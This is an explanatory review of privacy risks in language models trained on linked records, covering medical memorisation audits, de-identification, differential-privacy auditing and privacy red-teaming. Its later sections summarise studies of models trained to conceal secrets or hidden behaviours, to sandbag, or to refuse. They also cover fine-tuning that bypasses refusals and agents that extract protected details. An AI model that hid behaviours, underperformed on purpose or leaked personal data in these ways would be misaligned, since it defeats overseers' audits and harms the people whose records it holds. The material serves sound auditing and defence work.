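The audit did not test whether the model could infer an unstated fact, although an output that combines three of a patient's notes resembles a mosaic. The team identified patients with HIV from evidence in their notes, including explicit statements and very clear implications, so the model could reveal the diagnosis just by recalling what a note said. The gap of 0.223 is good evidence of leakage attributable to training, but it does not show that the model joined facts.

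Stitched text could still help an attacker, who might see two related passages side by side and combine the facts. To test whether the model itself can combine them, an auditor would have to train it on different selections of the notes.

The model in this experiment probably leaked more than a hospital's finished product would. The notes still contained names and dates of birth, and the model had made three passes over the data, although its loss on new patients was lowest after the first pass and rose after each of the next two. Stopping earlier would probably have reduced memorisation.

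The model had also had no post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Post-training might stop the model from continuing a patient's note, but it might also make the model more helpful to an attacker who asks a question. Later training does not necessarily erase what a model has memorised, as the next study shows.

### Other audits of medical language models

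Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested the medical model Meditron 7B before and after fine-tuning it to answer exam questions. With long prompts, both versions reproduced 87% of the passages that at least one of them reproduced from a collection of clinical guidelines. Guidelines are less sensitive than patient notes, but the result suggests that a hospital cannot rely on later fine-tuning to remove what a model has already memorized.

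They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to diagnose patients, using 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health that still contained identifying details. When they prompted it with the opening of each record, it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information (identifying details covered by US privacy law): 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The total does not show how many patients an attacker could identify. The team's example of a leaked name is a doctor's signature, and an attacker who has the opening of a record may already know who the patient is.

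The researchers then read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original notes. They found 98 sensitive details outside the legal definition, including histories of drug or alcohol use, family relationships and lab findings. They also found 30 protected details that their detection software had missed.

Longer prompts increased the copying. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a record, 2.3% of the model's outputs contained a run of 30 copied tokens. With 500 tokens, 28.2% did. The original Llama model, which had not been trained on these records, produced such runs in 7.2% of its outputs when given 500 tokens, so templates and predictable wording probably account for some of the copying.

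In a similar model from the same study, memorisation had increased substantially by the third or fourth pass over the data, but diagnostic accuracy did not peak until the seventh. Stopping training there would have avoided only some of the memorisation.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, examined what makes a model memorise a fact. In one experiment, each invented job applicant had a number that followed by a rule from other details in their file. The model learned the rule and memorised almost nothing when the rule was simple, but memorised the numbers when it was too hard to learn. This may help explain why Ronaghi's model did better on abortion and HIV than on depression, since a rare diagnosis is harder to predict from the rest of a file.

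The team also developed a way to limit memorisation. They trained one model on half of the records, then trained a second on the other half and penalised it for giving any token a much higher probability than the first model did. On clinical cases, this brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model, with little loss of usefulness. The penalty would not prevent memorisation of a fact that appears in both halves, so all of a person's linked records need to go in the same half.

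Not every clinical model leaks much. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about MIMIC-IV patients. They tried to tell which of 20,000 question-and-answer pairs it had trained on. The attack was hardly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.54, and it found only about 1.5% of the training pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Rewording the pairs made no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text.

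Nearly all this evidence comes from records in English. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2026), in *The Model’s Language Matters*, fine-tuned small models on medical texts in four languages. Given five-word prompts, the English model reproduced fewer than 1,000 different passages, while the French model reproduced about 1,200, the Spanish over 6,000 and the Italian over 8,000. Under membership inference, however, the English model was the most exposed, with an AUC of 0.57, and the Spanish the least, at 0.50.

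Mishra and colleagues attribute these differences to features of the languages, such as how repetitive the text is. But they started from a different model for each language, so the differences could come from the models. With only four languages and six measured features, some feature is likely to fit the results by chance. The study gives hospitals in Milan or Madrid good reason to run their own tests, but it does not show that Italian is inherently riskier than English.

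### Does removing names before training reduce the risk?

The most effective prompts in Ronaghi's audit used names, dates and places that de-identification is supposed to remove. Removing them from the notes would probably have made those prompts much less effective, but the team did not train a second model to test this. The models trained on MIMIC-IV codes had no names in their data and leaked less, but they also differed in size, design and type of record, so their results do not show how much de-identification helped.

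*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on artificial patient records with models fine-tuned on copies from which software had removed names, addresses and other identifiers. The researchers generated 5,000 records and added 100 more that each contained an invented medicine, such as "Mabsartinib".

Removing the identifiers gave little protection. The models learned the invented medicines about as well as before, because the software did not treat medicines as identifiers and left them in the text. Models can therefore learn rare facts from de-identified text, though this result does not show that an attacker could connect those facts to a person. That would depend on the quasi-identifiers left in the record.

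The researchers had more success when they asked a language model to rewrite each record and replace any detail rare enough to identify the patient. Models trained on the best rewritten records showed little sign of having learned the invented medicines, even when the original data contained 64 copies of each record. But rewriting can introduce medical errors. In the team's example, the rewritten record replaces Mabsartinib with imatinib, a real cancer drug, for a patient whose only listed problems are high blood pressure and tooth decay. A hospital that wants a model to learn about rare treatments may not be able to accept such errors.

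Software can also miss the names it is supposed to remove. In *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026), a combination of thirteen detection tools found 99.98% of references to people in German hospital discharge letters. On a mixed collection of documents, the figures were 99.1% for English, 93.2% for Chinese and 87.8% for Arabic. Missed names mattered more than the quality of the replacements. When the team replaced names in a set of emails only if at least two tools had found them, the number of names left rose from 152 to 1,816. An attacker trying to match emails to the right person then succeeded about five times as often.

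Maier and colleagues gave each person the same false name throughout a collection, which keeps that person's records connected. They did not train a model on the results, but a model can learn facts about a false name just as it can about a real one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested for this by attaching an invented code, such as "ZYRA-4927", to each of their clinical cases and then asking trained models for the diagnosis from the code alone. Models stopped at the best point in training had memorised some of the diagnoses, and models trained for too long revealed more.

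Anyone who learns a patient's code could therefore use it to query the model about that patient. A hospital could give each record a new code, so that no single code connects a patient's history in the model. But this would make it harder to train the model on how an illness develops from one visit to the next, which is often why the hospital linked the records.

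## Does differential privacy cover linked records, and how is it audited?

A privacy test measures what one attack achieves, and a better attack might achieve more. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what any attack, present or future, can achieve. For linked records, the protection depends on whose data the limit covers, because one person may have many records and other people's records may also reveal facts about that person.

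### The definition

Suppose the housing office could train its model with and without one particular record. Training involves chance, so either set of files could produce many different models. The training is differentially private if, for every set of possible outcomes,

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. An outcome can be anything the finished model does, such as answering "refuge" when someone asks about Marta.

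Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely one record can make any outcome. At an epsilon of 1, the record can make an outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely, and at 0 it would have no effect. Delta (δ) is a tiny extra probability that allows for rare outcomes outside that limit. If a model trained without the record had a 1% chance of answering "refuge", a model trained with it at an epsilon of 1 would have at most a 2.7% chance, plus delta. The limit holds whatever anyone later does with the model, provided they don't go back to the original files.

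### Training with clipping and noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, set out its steps:

1. Choose records at random, giving each the same small probability.
2. For each chosen record, compute its gradient, the direction and size of the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error on it.
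3. Clip the gradient, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a fixed threshold.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise in proportion to the threshold.
5. Adjust the weights using the noisy total, and repeat.

With a clipping threshold of 1, a gradient of length 5 from an unusual case note shrinks to length 1, while a gradient of length 0.8 from an ordinary note stays the same. Clipping limits how much any record can change the weights, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each step reveals a little more, so the total privacy loss grows roughly with the number of steps and the square of the selection probability, and falls with the square of the noise level.

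### Turning the limit into an audit

If the outcome is "the attack flags this record as a member", its probability is the true-positive rate (TPR) when the record was in the training data and the false-positive rate (FPR) when it was not. The definition then becomes a limit on membership inference:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

| Epsilon | e^ε | Most members any attack can find at a 1% false-positive rate |
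|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

In the last row, the formula gives more than 100%, so its swapped version sets the limit. An epsilon of 8 therefore allows an almost perfect attack, although real attacks usually do much worse.

An audit rearranges the formula to estimate epsilon from an attack's success:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

If an attack has a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and delta is negligible, epsilon is at least ln 20, or about 3. A claimed epsilon of 1 would therefore mean there is an error in the proof or the code. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) reports catching flawed implementations with an audit. The result would be consistent with a claimed epsilon of 8 but wouldn't confirm it, because a stronger attack might raise this lower bound.

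Both rates are estimates, so a careful auditor uses the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without, and the attack makes 200 correct flags and 10 false ones. With 95% confidence, the true-positive rate is at least 17.6% and the false-positive rate is at most 1.8%, so epsilon is at least 2.3. If the auditor had trained only 100 models of each kind and observed the same rates, with 20 correct flags and one false one, they could conclude only that epsilon is at least 0.8. Even with a perfect attack on 2,000 models, the auditor could not prove that epsilon is above 5.6, so a low result may only mean that the auditor trained too few models.

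Trying many attacks and reporting the best one also inflates the result. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which audits the protection of whole users, avoids this by fixing its attacks before the final trials. It also checks the swapped version of the inequality, which compares how often the attack correctly and wrongly reports that a canary is absent. It then uses the version that gives the higher epsilon.

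### Auditing in one training run

Training a large language model thousands of times for an audit is impractical, so Steinke and colleagues use many canaries in a single training run. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and scores every canary. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

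If delta is negligible, each guess has at most an e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1) chance of being right, which is 73% at an epsilon of 1 and 98.2% at 4. An auditor who gets 90 of 100 guesses right can therefore say with 95% confidence that epsilon is at least about 1.6.

Steinke and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 5,000 canaries. For claimed epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit found lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. They tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which they acknowledge lowers the confidence below the stated 95%. The auditor also had far more power than an ordinary attacker, because it could see every intermediate version of the model and plant artificial gradients directly. When the auditor could plant only images and see only the final model, adding ordinary training data made the bounds much looser.

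Steinke and colleagues could not tell whether the gap between the claimed and measured figures exists because the attacks are too weak or because the proof overestimates how much someone who sees only the finished model could learn.

Some of the gap comes from the audit method itself. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) identified three kinds of leak that a one-run audit can miss even with the best possible attack. First, if an algorithm publishes one random person's record in full, an auditor guessing about thousands of people learns about only that one. Second, an algorithm that occasionally publishes everything will probably look safe in a single run. Third, the effects of canaries can mask one another. If an algorithm reveals only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even, someone who knows whether each of the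 others was included can work out whether the last one was, but an auditor who doesn't know about any of them can only guess.

In a simulation with a claimed epsilon of 2, Keinan and colleagues found a lower bound of 0.49, which rose to 0.62 when they inserted more canaries. In a simpler test, telling the auditor the correct answer after each guess raised the bounds, because the auditor could account for the canaries already revealed.

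One-run audits also cannot use the strongest membership attacks. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) rules out LiRA and RMIA because both need reference models, and instead scores each canary by its loss alone. *UniAud* (2025) warns that one-run audits without access to the model's internals may understate the real risk.

### How the choice of canary changes the result

In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a claimed epsilon of 4 and audited it using only the final model's output probabilities. They made 1,000 canaries, each a random string of tokens followed by one secret token, and included about half of them in the training data. The table shows the average lower bound on epsilon across four tests, at 95% confidence.

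| Secret token | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|
| A new token added to the vocabulary for the audit | 0.97 |
| A token that rarely follows the one before it | 0.54 |
| One of the rarest tokens in the data | 0.49 |
| A token the original model considers very unlikely | 0.23 |
| A random token | 0.09 |

An auditor who used random tokens would have reported almost no leakage from the same training method. Panda and colleagues argue that developers who rely on random canaries underestimate how much their models memorise. Repetition also affected the results. In one comparison at the same claimed epsilon, the audit detected no leakage when the model was trained on each canary about once, but found a lower bound of 0.91 when it was trained on each about ten times.

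That canary measures a worst case that real data may never reach, because no patient's notes contain a token invented for an audit. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) made more realistic canaries by asking a language model to write office emails at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. They mixed the emails into the Enron collection and fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models on the combined set.

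One experiment added so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. Some of the generated emails used as canaries revealed worrying leakage that every older type of canary missed. Leakage counted as worrying if an attack did at least as well as finding 75% of the included canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of the others. No single temperature was best for generating the emails, because models fine-tuned with a small set of extra weights memorised fairly natural text most easily, while models with more room to learn memorised stranger text. An auditor should therefore try several types of canary.

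Researchers can also optimise canaries by computer. On image models, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports lower bounds on privacy loss several times higher than earlier canaries gave, though the improvement was less consistent at an epsilon of 1.

A hospital might keep its model private and release only artificial records that it generates. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found that canaries designed for auditing a model work less well in this case, because very odd text has little influence on the model's usual output. Mitchell and colleagues trained a second model on the artificial text and searched it for traces of the original canaries. They could still detect many canaries and reconstruct parts of some, but keeping the first model private substantially reduced the leakage.

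All these methods require planning before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit a model after training. Web text and computer code contain random strings such as file fingerprints and shortened links. An auditor can generate new strings by the same rules and check whether the model ranks the original above the new ones. A hospital could try this with randomly generated sample codes in its records, but not with patient numbers issued in order, because a model could learn the sequence.

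### One person with many records

Differential privacy protects one unit of data, which the developer chooses. If the unit is a single record, the protection is weaker for a person who has several. When epsilon is 1, removing one record can change an outcome's probability by up to a factor of e, so removing ten can change it by up to e^10, or about 22,000, although the person's epsilon rises only from 1 to 10. Delta also grows, by a factor of about 12,800. Record-level protection explains why some of the patients in Knolle and colleagues' study exceeded the limit.

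*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to protect everything a person contributed. In the first, the developer caps the number of records per person and adds enough noise to protect that many records together. For DP-SGD, there are tighter ways to calculate the privacy loss than multiplying epsilon by the cap. In the second, the developer samples people instead of records, averages the gradients of each person's records, and clips the average, so that a patient with 200 letters has the same maximum influence on a training step as a patient with one.

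Either method requires knowing which records belong to the same person, so linking the files before training makes a per-person guarantee possible. Linking errors weaken that guarantee. If the program fails to match Marta's housing file to her repair requests, it treats her as two people, so her epsilon can double.

A per-person guarantee covers the mosaic effect when the combination needs that person's own records. Suppose other records show that Flat 3 is a refuge, but only Marta's files connect her to it. A model trained without her files could only guess that she lives in a refuge. Training on them can make the model at most e^ε times as likely to output this, plus δ, however it joins the facts. If the chance is 1% without her files, an ε of 1 keeps it below about 3% with them, whereas an ε of 10 gives no useful limit.

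To audit such a guarantee, a tester should invent people with records in each file, then flip one coin per person to decide whether to include all of that person's records or none. A canary made of a single record could show little leakage even if several records together revealed a lot.

The unit of protection is harder to define for text, because a note in one tenant's file may describe another tenant. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that differential privacy protects people only as much as withholding one user's data would. If Marta's sister has told the office where Marta lives, the sister's file can reveal the address even after the office removes every record filed under Marta's name.

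### When other people's records give the answer

In 2011, the computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala challenged the popular claim that differential privacy makes no assumptions about how data arise. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) recounts that in a 2012 paper they said they had proved that differential privacy "assumes independence between records".

Differential privacy can protect people less when their records are correlated. Suppose a clinic publishes how many of a family's ten members have an infection, with noise that gives each person an epsilon of 1. An attacker knows that the infection spreads to everyone in a home or to nobody, so the true count is 0 or 10. The noise hides a difference of one person, but with a difference of ten, the published count can change the attacker's odds that any given member is infected by a factor of up to e^10.

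*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* replies that records need to be independent only for a different guarantee, that an attacker learns little about each person. Differential privacy guarantees that including a person's record has little effect, however closely the records are related. If one family member withdrew, the other nine members' records could still change the odds by a factor of up to e^9, or about 8,100, so that person's own record was not the main source of the leak.

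*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that a differentially private release can reveal more about one entry than epsilon suggests, but only when entries are correlated. The release can reveal much less when the attacker is very uncertain about the data. Kifer and Machanavajjhala defined "free-lunch privacy", which limits what an attacker learns under any correlation. It requires the output to be almost the same for any two datasets, so little can be learned from the output.

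*The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) continues the dispute, arguing that correlations may make the stated guarantees inaccurate in most practical situations. It studies local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their data before sharing it.

Linked records are normally correlated because they connect relatives, colleagues and neighbours. The housing office could protect each household as a single unit, but this would require adding more noise. Even that might not hide what Flat 3 is for, since the clues may be spread across many households' files.

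Differential privacy also leaves population patterns in the model, so the model Jayaraman and Evans trained with it could still help an attacker infer facts about patients in general.

### What VaultGemma gained and lost

Google released VaultGemma in 2025 as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has 1 billion parameters and an epsilon of at most 2. To keep the noise from drowning out the data, Google trained on an average of about 518,000 pieces of text per step.

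That epsilon protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. A long document can fill several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, counting each copy separately. Under the simple rule of multiplying epsilon by the number of copies, a one-sequence document included seven times would have an epsilon of 14. The epsilon for someone who appears on many web pages could be even higher.

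Google's extraction test found no memorised text in VaultGemma, but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. Newer Gemma models memorise less than older ones, but the model tested in *VaultGemma* uses the older Gemma 2 design. Like other 50-token tests, this one provides little evidence about short facts.

Training with differential privacy also lowered VaultGemma's scores substantially. The table compares them with the scores of a newer model of the same size and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

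| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. But Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that VaultGemma wrote less accurate articles than the other Gemma models.

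They then fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles about topics that included AI products released after its original training. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims it wrote about the AI topics were correct. Fine-tuning without differential privacy raised this to 37.7%. With differential privacy, the figure was 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8, so at 8 the model had learned nothing measurable from the AI articles.

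Privately trained models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data, and under stricter privacy limits they did not learn it even at the highest number of repetitions tested. This helps protect a fact like Marta's address, but a hospital may want its model to learn about a treatment that only three patients have received. The models also made false statements in place of the facts they hadn't learned, so private training could make a model more likely to give a patient a diagnosis they don't have.

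Many organisations will apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an existing model. *VaultGemma* warns that this leaves the original training data unprotected. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably change what GPT-J had already learned. A hospital that fine-tunes this way limits what its own notes add to the model, but the model may still retain a news story about one of its patients from the original training data.

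## What can red-teaming find that fixed tests miss?

Most of the tests described so far give a model a fixed list of prompts, but an attacker who gets a useless reply can try a different question. In red-teaming, people or automated agents also choose each question based on the last answer. This can reveal facts that a fixed list would miss, but the results are harder to measure and repeat.

### Why one question may not be enough

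A model can store a fact and still fail to give it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They showed each model the article up to the point where the fact appeared, and counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. When the researchers took the article away and asked for immediate answers, the same models could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts. When models reasoned in writing before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly.

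The researchers counted a fact as recalled only if the model could answer four versions of the question, two of which ran in the reverse direction, whereas an attacker needs only one version to work. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall, although the best models had stored them almost as often as popular ones. Marta's address is more obscure than anything on Wikipedia, so one failed question about it is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

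Written reasoning can also mislead. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), a model that invents a fact while reasoning is more likely to give a false final answer.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also affect what leaks. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, held ten-message conversations with three older models that had been trained on the Enron emails. Each conversation opened with the first words of a real email and continued with prompts such as "My email address is". With each message, the models also received two Wikipedia passages, much as a chatbot with a search tool would. The models output 3.6 to 4.9 times as many real email addresses and phone numbers when the researchers kept the whole conversation in the input as when they cleared it after each message. For the largest model, the average number disclosed per conversation rose from 0.33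 to 1.16. Without the Wikipedia passages, keeping the conversation had no consistent effect.

Adapting the questions did not help in this experiment. One script added to each prompt up to three words from the model's last reply, and it drew out fewer details than the fixed prompts when the models had both the passages and the full conversation. Agents that plan several questions ahead can do much better. In *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), such agents obtained protected details from another AI agent up to 75% of the time, while carefully written fixed attacks failed. The targeted agent could read those details in a user profile, so the paper measured how well it protected information, not what its model had memorised.

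### Running a privacy red-team exercise

The housing office could organise an exercise on its own model like this:

1. Choose the people and facts. The office picks some tenants at random and adds others who may be more exposed, such as those with many records. For each fact, it writes down the right answer and the records needed to infer it. If it planted invented tenants before training, it can use them and avoid exposing real people to the questioners.
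2. Decide what the attacker knows. A former partner might know Marta's full name, birth date, old address and children's names. The office also sets the level of access and a budget, such as 50 messages per tenant.
3. Let the questioners adapt. People who have worked in housing may think of routes that an automated agent would miss, while agents can try many more questions. They might ask who manages the flats on Mill Lane, or get the model to draft a letter to Marta. None of them should know the right answers.
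4. Collect final answers. Each questioner commits to one answer per tenant and notes how confident they are.
5. Check the answers against the records. The person checking should not know which model produced them.
6. Repeat the exercise on a model trained in the same way but without these records.

Results need careful checking because a questioner can supply the answer without noticing. In the main experiment by Khaderi and colleagues, 29% to 53% of the matches were already in the text the model had been reading. Other matches could have been guesses, since many Enron addresses consist of a first name and a surname. When the researchers excluded every address that a model could have built from names in the conversation or in its own reply, disclosure was still 3.6 to 4.4 times as high with the conversation as without it.

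Asking the comparison model exactly the same questions shows whether their wording gave the answer away. But the questioners chose those questions in response to the first model's replies, so they should also question the comparison model from scratch, without knowing which model it is.

Suppose the questioners get 22 of 40 tenants right with the trained model and 13 of 40 with the comparison model. The gap is 22.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 points if the results are independent, so the true gap could be close to zero or above 40. An exercise of this size is better for finding a line of questioning that works than for measuring how many people are exposed. If the questioners find that asking about the building first helps, the office can turn that sequence into a fixed test and run it on thousands of tenants.

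### Refusal or absence?

A model that declines to discuss Marta's address may or may not have stored it. Developers usually teach refusals in post-training, after the model has learned most of its facts.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues studied models whose Chinese developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They asked 90 questions ten times each and counted how many of more than 1,500 known facts appeared in the answers. One Qwen3 model gave 26% of the facts at first and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have stored them. Unusual prompt formats also drew more facts out of much larger models, but no method removed all the false answers.

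The censored model could also spot falsehoods in its own answers almost as well as an uncensored model could when the researchers presented those answers as another model's work. Similarly, a housing model that will not state Marta's address might still confirm or reject addresses suggested to it.

These political facts appear all over the web, so the study doesn't show how well the methods would recover a detail from a single record. It still shows why the housing office should test more than the version it plans to release. If the office saved a copy before safety training, it can ask that copy the same questions. It can also fine-tune a copy of the final model to answer questions about other tenants, then ask about Marta. The comparison model needs the same fine-tuning, because the examples might only teach a model to guess more boldly.

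Fine-tuning worked better than questioning in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which performed below their real ability under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task, however, consistently brought out the models' full performance. The study tested for hidden skills rather than facts about people, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can try the same method to get past its refusals.

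### How often do auditors find a planted secret?

Researchers can measure how well these methods work by training a model to hide something and asking an auditor to find it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying any knowledge of it. The secret was a word the model hinted at, a coded instruction in its prompt, or the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for.

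With the best prompting methods, the auditor found the instruction and the gender over 90% of the time, though it had five guesses at the instruction, and random guessing would get the gender right half the time. Almost nothing the auditor tried made the model reveal the secret word directly. The researchers think this is because training had strongly suppressed that word.

Neither the word nor the gender appeared in the training data. The models inferred them from examples, as GPT-3.5 inferred that City 50337 was Paris. Auditors can therefore sometimes recover a fact that no training document states. However, hundreds of training examples pointed to each of these secrets, while only a few records may show where one tenant lives.

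*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on a larger scale. It trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the models rarely disclosed their behaviour when questioned. An automated agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

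The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. Its best tool, which automatically generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. On the models trained most effectively to conceal their behaviour, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model might find more.

Finding a fact about one tenant could be harder than finding that a model flatters people, because flattery shows up in many conversations. Marta's address might come up only when somebody asks about her or her building. But the housing office knows which fact it is looking for, while the agent in *AuditBench* had to work out what was wrong.

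### Reading the model's internal activity

A tester with access to a model's weights can look for facts the model hasn't stated by examining its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model reads a prompt. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared ways of ranking possible answers to factual questions. Across three models, rankings based on activations revealed on average 40% more knowledge than the best rankings based on output.

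In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models, called oracles, to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. For one test, they fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people. They gave each model only a person's name, passed its activations to the oracle, and asked the oracle about details such as the person's favourite food. The oracles were right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

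When asked the same questions directly, the fine-tuned models got over 80% right. An oracle's failure is therefore poor evidence that a fact is absent from the model. Accuracy also depended on wording, falling almost to chance when the researchers turned the direct questions into yes-or-no questions.

Activation oracles have done better on concealed facts. They named a model's secret word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. But they often guess wrong, and it is hard to tell from an answer how reliable it is. More training may not solve this. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that developed blind spots for particular concepts after training on activations from models with hidden knowledge.

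The housing office could use an oracle to find leads, then check them with direct questions. It should also apply the oracle to the comparison model. When Cywiński's team took readings from the original models, which had never learned the secrets, the readings generally didn't help the auditor.

### When the system makes the join

Many organisations connect a model to a search engine or a database, or build it into an agent that works through a task in steps. Such a system can combine facts that the model never learned in training.

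In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that searches the web for information about a person, using what it finds to choose its next search. They tried it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, giving it only each person's name and affiliation to start.

| Who did the search | Facts per person | Correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
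| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. In a second study, the agent, now using GPT-4.1, profiled 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds. It found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers, who checked their own profiles, confirmed that 92% of the facts were accurate.

These totals include both mosaic inferences and facts stated on a single page, such as someone's job history. In one clear case of mosaic inference, the agent used a volunteer's location-tagged posts to identify weekday visits to cafés near their work, weekends in another city and regular meals at expensive restaurants. From these it inferred the volunteer's weekly commute, where the family home was and roughly how much money they had to spend. The volunteer confirmed all of this and said that no single source revealed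 it.

Without web search, the models got almost nothing right about the computer scientists. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the facts were not in the weights. Refusals could also explain the result for some models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 70% of the requests made without search. DeepSeek V3 never declined and still got no facts right, which is better evidence that its weights lacked them, though more persistent questioning might have recovered something. Refusals also depended on how the request was presented. Gemini's own research tool rejected every request, but the same model declined only 3% when Chen's agent divided the work into smaller steps.

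Patil and colleagues also compared defences in their experiment with agents that each held a harmless table. The results below show how often three of these defences blocked the attacker, and how often harmless requests that needed several tables succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons about its own table | 31% | 34% | 70.5% | 64–69% |
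| Each agent considers what the questioner may be trying to infer | 89% | 97% | 94% | 53–62% |
| Agents share the history of questions and any one can block a reply | 87% | 90% | 88% | 66–70% |

The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the tables, so these results approximate the worst case from that attacker. A real attacker would have to work out the plan, though a more capable attacker might carry it out better.

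In both studies, the agents read the facts from web pages or tables during the test, so neither study measures what is in a model's weights. Deleting someone's records from the training data would not have prevented these inferences. To find out where its own system gets an answer, the housing office can test the trained model and the comparison model, each with search on and off. If both succeed only with search on, the information came from the web.

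An agent can also combine facts from the model's weights with facts it finds by searching. Suppose the model has memorised Marta's address and the grants office puts its list of funded flats online. An agent could recall the address and look it up in the list. Only the trained model with search switched on would succeed, so testing the weights or the search tool alone would miss the leak. The formula for joint gain also applies here, with search as the second source.

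### Skill, luck and false answers

The result of a red-team exercise depends on who takes part and whether they use the tools they have. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on long conversations with models, describes a study in which the attacker's quality and the judge's reliability both substantially changed the measured success rate. In two thirds of the *AuditBench* runs that offered one useful prompting tool, the auditing agent never tried it.

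Red-teaming results also depend on luck. One *AuditBench* model was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this by chat alone in only 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, ten separate investigations would have about a 48% chance of finding it at least once, and it would take 47 to reach a 95% chance. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found a hidden objective in an earlier exercise, but human tests are harder to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't investigate the same model again.

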